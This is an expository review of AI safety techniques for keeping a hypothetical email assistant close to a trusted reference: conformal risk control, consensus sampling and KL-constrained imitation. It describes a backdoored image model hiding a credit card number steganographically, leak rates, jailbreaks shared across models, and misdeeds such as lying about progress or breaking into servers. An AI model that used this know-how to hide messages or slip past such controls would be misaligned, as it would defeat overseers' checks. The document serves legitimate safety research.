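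The theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation when the log includes actions from several successive policies. The practical version treats those policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The experiments are therefore important for showing whether this approximation works.

### Three experiments

One experiment tested only the risk-control step, without a policy. The researchers took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions and dropped individual claims whose confidence fell below a threshold. They set the threshold to limit the share of the remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase that share, because the filter may drop a true claim, and earlier conformal methods could handle this only by being very cautious. Across 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the new method kept the average false share at or below the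 target and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives.

Another experiment used the full method to choose which records a prediction model should learn from next. The three datasets covered robot-arm movements, airfoil noise and medical spending. An unconstrained learner tends to choose unusual records, and the researchers made those records likely to break an artificial rule. When the tolerated violation rate was 20%, the method kept violations at that rate while prediction error fell, sometimes below the unconstrained learner's. The method started with only about ten calibration records, though each run made just ten choices.

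The hardest test was a simplified version of protein design. A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which were invalid, and further training favored sequences that scored well. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became invalid. With control, the invalid share followed the stated tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. This is good evidence that the tolerance setting controls the invalid share, but weaker evidence about safety, since few people would deploy an assistant that breaks the rules 60% of the time.

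A supplementary comparison illustrates the tuning problem described at the start of this section. A standard optimizer violated its constraint more often than the permitted 40% of the time at all three randomness settings tested. Adding conformal policy control brought the violation rate below 40% at each setting, with similar or better rewards.

### What the log can't cover

The guarantee depends on the mix of situations staying the same. If a new type of scam appears, the company has to recalibrate, and until then the 5% figure may be wrong.

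The tolerance is also an average. An assistant meets a 5% tolerance if it draws complaints about 1% of messages on ordinary days and 81% on the one day in twenty when there is a crisis. Even a steady 5% means two or three complaints in a day of fifty messages. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a method for limiting the risk of unusually bad outcomes, called tail risk, in long tasks. Before each step, the software compares the estimated tail risk with the remaining risk budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the software tries alternatives a set number of times, such as three. If none fits, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

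The most serious limit is that the log can miss harms. If nobody checked whether the user's mail leaked salaries, every leak counts as harmless, and the log has no entries for situations she never faced. Even for a harm that somebody checked, the imaginary entry alone contributes about one part in 1,000 when the log has 1,000 entries. The company therefore can't use this log to set a cap for a tolerance of one in a million. It would need about a million entries, which is similar to the number the rule of three gives.

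### Other guarantees of this kind

Several groups have extended conformal methods to harms that don't consistently rise or fall as the setting increases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) considers choosing among $m$ settings with $n$ calibration examples, and proves that the excess over the target is of order $\sqrt{\ln(m)/n}$. Trying more settings therefore raises the excess only slightly, but halving it takes four times the data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that the chosen setting barely changes when the data change slightly. Both methods adjust a setting that affects the loss directly, whereas Prinster and colleagues adjust the policy.

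In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) use doing nothing as the reference. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of people and harms 40% by the same amount. A policy that maximizes the average benefit would treat everyone. Their method instead tests, for each person, the hypothesis that treatment would leave them worse off, and treats only those for whom the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With data from a randomized experiment and a tolerance of 5%, it harms at most 50 of every 1,000 new people on average. The method uses observable substitutes for harm because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated.

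A company that wants a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average can use *Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. These return a policy only when the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that it meets the constraint. Prinster and colleagues point out that this approach is more conservative, and that it can't make somebody else's unsafe model safe to run, whereas rejection sampling can.

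### When no single reference is trusted

All of this starts from a policy already known to be acceptable. A company might instead have several models and believe that most of them are safe without knowing which. Consensus sampling, the method from Kalai and colleagues described in the last section, covers this case. Suppose models A and B are reasonable, model C always deletes, and the company counts on $s=2$ of the three being safe. The chance of accepting a sampled reply is then the average of its two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three:

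| Action | A | B | C | Average of two lowest | Average of all | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 70% |
| Leave | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.163 | 58% |
| Delete | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.337 | 1.5% |

A model picked at random would delete the message 34% of the time. Consensus sampling deletes it in about 1.1% of its answers. With at most $R=10$ tries, the theorem limits this to 5%, ten times the average rate of the two safest models.

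The fifth column adds up to $Z = 0.45$, the chance that any one try succeeds. The chance of no answer after $R$ tries is exactly $(1-Z)^R$, which is 9% for four tries and 0.25% for ten. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a sampler that always answers can't guarantee a risk below $1/Z$ times that of the safest models. That factor is 2.2 here, but it would be a million if the models hardly overlapped and $Z$ were one in a million.

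Consensus sampling is meant especially for hidden harms. A model can encode a secret message in an ordinary-looking image so well that no inspection reveals it, but other models would give that exact image a very low probability. In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned one of that source's pictures, and by $R=4$ it answered every prompt. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the source hiding the numbers was easy to catch because it gave probability 1 to its own picture. The protection also weakens with repeated use, because each reply at $R=4$ can leak up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. In the worst case, 29 replies could leak a 67-bit number.

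#### If the models share a flaw

If every model deletes a certain message, the average of the lowest probabilities equals the average of all the probabilities, and the rule always accepts the deletion. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreak prompts work on many models.

Current models share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, on 568 forecasting questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. In *LLMs as a Jury*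 (2026), unanimous answers from four models of different families were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These are errors of knowledge, and malicious conduct might be less correlated, but agreement among four models should not be counted as four independent judgments.

If a company trains its models in the same way, they share flaws, but if it trains them differently, they may word their replies so differently that they almost never agree. The email assistant can avoid much of this problem by applying the rule only to the choice between accepting, leaving and deleting, and letting one model write the text, but then the rule doesn't protect the wording.

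#### Removing the refusals

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After $R$ failures, it shortlists the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that rate it highest. Its risk is at most $R$ times the safe models' average risk, plus $(1-Z)^R$ times the chance that this fallback is harmful. The second term is negligible only if most models are safe and their outputs overlap substantially. With $Z=0.01$ and ten tries, the fallback handles 90% of prompts, so the theorem gives almost no protection.

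The paper reports that the share of prompts answered by a safe model rose about sixfold on average, but this measure counts a refusal as a failure. When most of the models were safe, the original method refused 72% of prompts, and an unsafe model answered about 8%. The new version refused none, and unsafe models answered about 17%. Unsafe models' share of the answers given therefore fell from 28% to 17%, but a company that can safely leave a message for the user would get about twice as many answers from models it shouldn't trust. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering a safe model's probabilities, so real ones might behave differently.

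### Which method to use

| Situation | Method | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted reference and a log of the harm in question | Conformal policy control | Stable conditions, and computable probabilities for both policies |
| A trusted reference, but a harm too rare for any log | A quantilizer or a fixed ratio cap | A separate estimate of how often the reference causes the harm |
| A trusted person who can answer questions | The cautious imitator from the last section | A correct model of that person among the candidates |
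| A choice between treating people and leaving them alone | Jin and Egami's method | Preferably a randomized experiment |
| Several models, some unknown few of them unsafe | Consensus sampling | Overlapping outputs, separate flaws, and someone to handle refusals |
| The same models, with an answer needed every time | The version without refusals | A safe majority and high overlap |

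## What closeness to the reference costs in capability

A company that limits how far its assistant may depart from the user also limits how much better than the user it can become. Suppose that on any given day she has a one-in-a-million chance of spotting a way to halve the company's supply costs. The cheapest way to make the assistant spot it every day is to copy her behavior on exactly the days when she does. If $p$ is her chance of success, the assistant is $1/p$ times as likely as she is to produce each such day, so

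$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln\frac1p=\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx 13.8\ \text{nats}.$$

Spotting it on half of all days costs 6.2 nats.

Now suppose she also has a one-in-a-million chance of selling the customer list to a competitor. Making that certain also requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. The divergence depends only on probabilities, so it is the same for an insight and a misdeed that are equally rare. This is also true of total variation, chi-squared divergence and likelihood-ratio caps. No limit on distance alone can permit one and forbid the other, so the company has to rely on the proxy reward to favor the insight.

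Under a KL budget, a more honest reference hardly helps. Even if the user would sell the list only once in a billion days, an assistant with a budget of 13.8 nats could sell it on about 70% of days.

Wang and colleagues complain that safeguards of this kind suppress valuable improvement along with the exploits. How much improvement a safeguard suppresses depends on how rare that improvement is among the user's own replies. An assistant that always writes the sort of reply the user manages one time in ten diverges from the user by only 2.3 nats.

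### Where staying close to people helped

In some tasks, staying close to human behavior makes a system more capable. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which players need allies, and in the "no-press" version they can communicate only through their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, trained by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full game against six humanlike agents. People use only a few of the many conventions by which a group can cooperate, and an agent that plays only against itself may not learn those few, just as an agent that invented its own language through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

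Diplodocus, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, was trained by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from a model that imitates human players. In 200 games, each with one bot and six anonymous humans, two versions of Diplodocus earned the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on Elo, a standard rating of playing strength. Diplodocus modeled the other players as staying close to the human imitator but used a weaker penalty for its own moves, so the reference served more to predict other players than to constrain the agent.

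Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, measured human-likeness directly. In chess, they started with Maia1900, a network that imitates fairly strong amateurs, and added a search that looks ahead but stays near the network's choices. Maia1900 alone predicted 53.2% of the players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, but it fell to 52.4% as the researchers let the search move further from the network's choices. With some settings, the combined system won over 90% of games against Maia1900 and still predicted human moves better. In Diplomacy, a related method predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

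Maia1900 plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it imitates, probably because strong players plan and the network doesn't. Some of the capability lost by staying close to an imitator therefore comes from the imitator's own weakness.

Driving gives a more mixed result. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. The reward covered only reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In some runs, they added a KL penalty toward an imitator of human drivers. They then tested the cars among recorded human traffic:

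| Training | Human data | Reached goal safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, anchored | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, anchored | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but made cars leave the road more often, so overall success hardly changed. Cornelisse and colleagues also report that anchored cars drove more like people on a standard realism test. In one example, the unanchored car drove through narrow gaps while the anchored one waited. But the recorded traffic couldn't react to either car, and the penalty measures KL from the human anchor to the car, which only weakly discourages actions the anchor never takes.

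In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself and became stronger than any person. According to Jacob and colleagues, systems trained to imitate top players had not passed the middle expert ranks on online servers. They add that people find the moves of self-taught systems hard to understand, even when they can question the system's analysis. Strange moves don't hurt a Go player, who can win without the opponent's cooperation. An email assistant needs suppliers to cooperate, so its job is more like Diplomacy.

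### Ways past the demonstrator's level

An imitator can outperform the people it copies by averaging out their individual mistakes. Suppose clerks handle an invoice correctly 70% of the time and make each of three different mistakes 10% of the time. *Low-temperature sampling* makes likely actions likelier. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, for example, raises the correct action to

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+3\times0.1^2}\approx 94\%.$$

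If 70% of clerks instead make the *same* mistake and the rest are right, squaring lowers the correct action from 30% to about 16%.

*Transcendence* (2024) reports chess models that beat the players in their training data this way. It attributes the gain to removing errors and presents no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The method seems to work less well when the imitated players are strong. The weakest Maia models seemed to outplay the people they imitated, but the strongest didn't, even at low temperature, except in very fast games that leave little time for planning.

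Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a similar sharpening method on a 4-billion-parameter base model. Sharpening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On 60 harder problems from AIME, a high school math competition, sharpening was no more accurate than choosing the most likely token each time.

A company can also run many imitators, or one very fast one. A million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing a one-in-a-million insight. Repeated attempts work well where someone can recognize success. The base model that Zhang and colleagues used solved 10% of 120 AIME problems in one attempt and 62% within 256 attempts. But keeping the best of a million attempts is best-of-n sampling, so a misdeed that the selection favors can also become up to a million times as likely.

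Christiano's idea of imitating a person working with an AI helper, now usually called *amplification*, improves the reference instead. In the Arbital essay's example, the helper performs basic motions and the imitator learns to string them together. That imitator can then help a person demonstrate something harder. If this help raises the chance of an insight from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence from the reference needed to make the insight certain falls from 13.8 nats to 6.9.

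But errors can accumulate over the rounds. Suppose each new imitator gets 0.1% of questions wrong that the person and helper would have answered correctly, each person consults the helper ten times per question, and one bad answer from the helper makes the person's answer wrong. The error rate can then reach 0.1% in the first round, 1.1% in the second and 11.1% in the third. The human record also gives little evidence of what the assisted person would do with the extra ability, so the company has to check the reference again each round.

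### Learning over months

Some critics think all of these methods leave out the main source of human ability, people's continual learning. If the user spent six months mastering a new accounting system, her record shows how she works with it now. An imitator with fixed weights may copy her current work well and still be unable to master the next system.

One critic proposes training a network on a complete record of how AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, progressed from beginner to grandmaster. The network would then have to continue that progress to far above human level without changing its weights. The critic is confident that it would fail, because AlphaZero improved by playing games and updating its weights, and a record of the results doesn't provide that process.

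Defenders answer that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would learn too. It could write out positions and evaluate them as it went. That seems possible in principle, but nobody in the exchange had tested it. The obvious fix is to let the imitator keep training on results, but this weakens the argument for its safety. If people are kind to the ghosts when they play Pac-Man, their imitator will be kind too, but further training on the score will probably make it stop being kind.

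### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Most leading models go through reinforcement learning, so it matters whether this training takes them beyond their base model's abilities. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when both had enough attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The paper concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which allowed thousands of attempts, one trained model kept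 2,388 of the solutions its starting model could find, lost 175 and gained 48 new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens. The usual algorithm samples a group of answers and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of 16, a solution with a one-in-a-million chance would appear in about one group in 62,500. This limit comes from the sampling, so removing a KL penalty doesn't lift it.

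Developers can get past this limit by adding a teacher's solutions to training. In five model settings, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. When they added 20 problems with teacher-written solutions in each of three rounds, pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can gain new abilities by copying a stronger teacher.

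Partial credit can work without a teacher. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming puzzle in a new language, which their starting model never solved in 128 attempts per problem. Training failed when they rewarded only complete success. They then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete success. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then suddenly improved and eventually solved them all.

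Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, report that models trained for a long time with periodic reference resets also solved problems the base model never did. Wu and colleagues found the losses described above in a model from the same project, and the two papers share four authors. Both findings can be true, because a model can gain some solutions while losing more. There is also evidence that models learn new combinations of old skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models that learned to build arithmetic expressions could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with new structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models can learn such combinations when they already have the component skills.

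Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the gain from training by changing about 4% of the base model's tokens. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's. With 256 attempts per problem, this hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the trained model and the base model each solved about 61%. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than one would judge from its own pass@256.

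Rewarding only correct final answers seems mostly to sharpen what a small model can already do, while partial credit, teachers and longer training can add to it. No finite number of failures proves that a base model couldn't solve a problem, and 128 failures show only that its chance of success on each attempt is probably below about 2%.

### Binding conduct while leaving results free

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Leading AI systems now prove theorems that no human had proved, so the human record doesn't limit the results AI can reach. It is also a poor reference for judging how AI reaches such results. Suppose a proof needs 100 unusual steps, and a good mathematician would take each one with probability 1/10. An AI that reliably produces the proof must diverge from the mathematician by $100\ln 10\approx 230$ nats, and a limit high enough to allow that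 would permit practically any misdeed.

But nobody needs the *proof* to look human. People care whether the AI stole computing time, broke into a server or lied about its progress while finding it. Let $x$ be the result and $c$ the conduct that led to it. The chain rule separates them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(x)\,\|\,\rho(x)\big)}_{\text{results}}+\underbrace{\sum_x\pi(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(c\mid x)\,\|\,\rho(c\mid x)\big)}_{\text{conduct}}$$

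A developer can limit only the conduct term and leave the results term unlimited. With a conduct limit of 0.08 nats, the probability of a misdeed that mathematicians would commit once in a million projects stays below about 1%, however original the proof is.

The formula depends on how people behave when they reach result $x$, which is undefined if nobody ever has. The developer would have to substitute how mathematicians behave when working on hard problems in general. That substitute is probably reasonable for judging lying or breaking into servers, but less so for decisions such as how to coordinate a thousand copies of oneself.

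The separation also works only when the result is harmless by itself. A proof can stay in a file until a proof checker and some people have examined it. But a program acts as soon as someone runs it, and a mathematical result that breaks a widely used encryption method is dangerous once anyone reads it. Someone has to decide which results are harmless enough to leave unconstrained, and the human reference doesn't provide a way to decide that.

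Most of the email assistant's results are also conduct, because sending a message affects the supplier. The company could still let the assistant search freely for the best meeting schedule, which the user can check before anyone acts on it, and keep its sending, deleting and promising close to hers.
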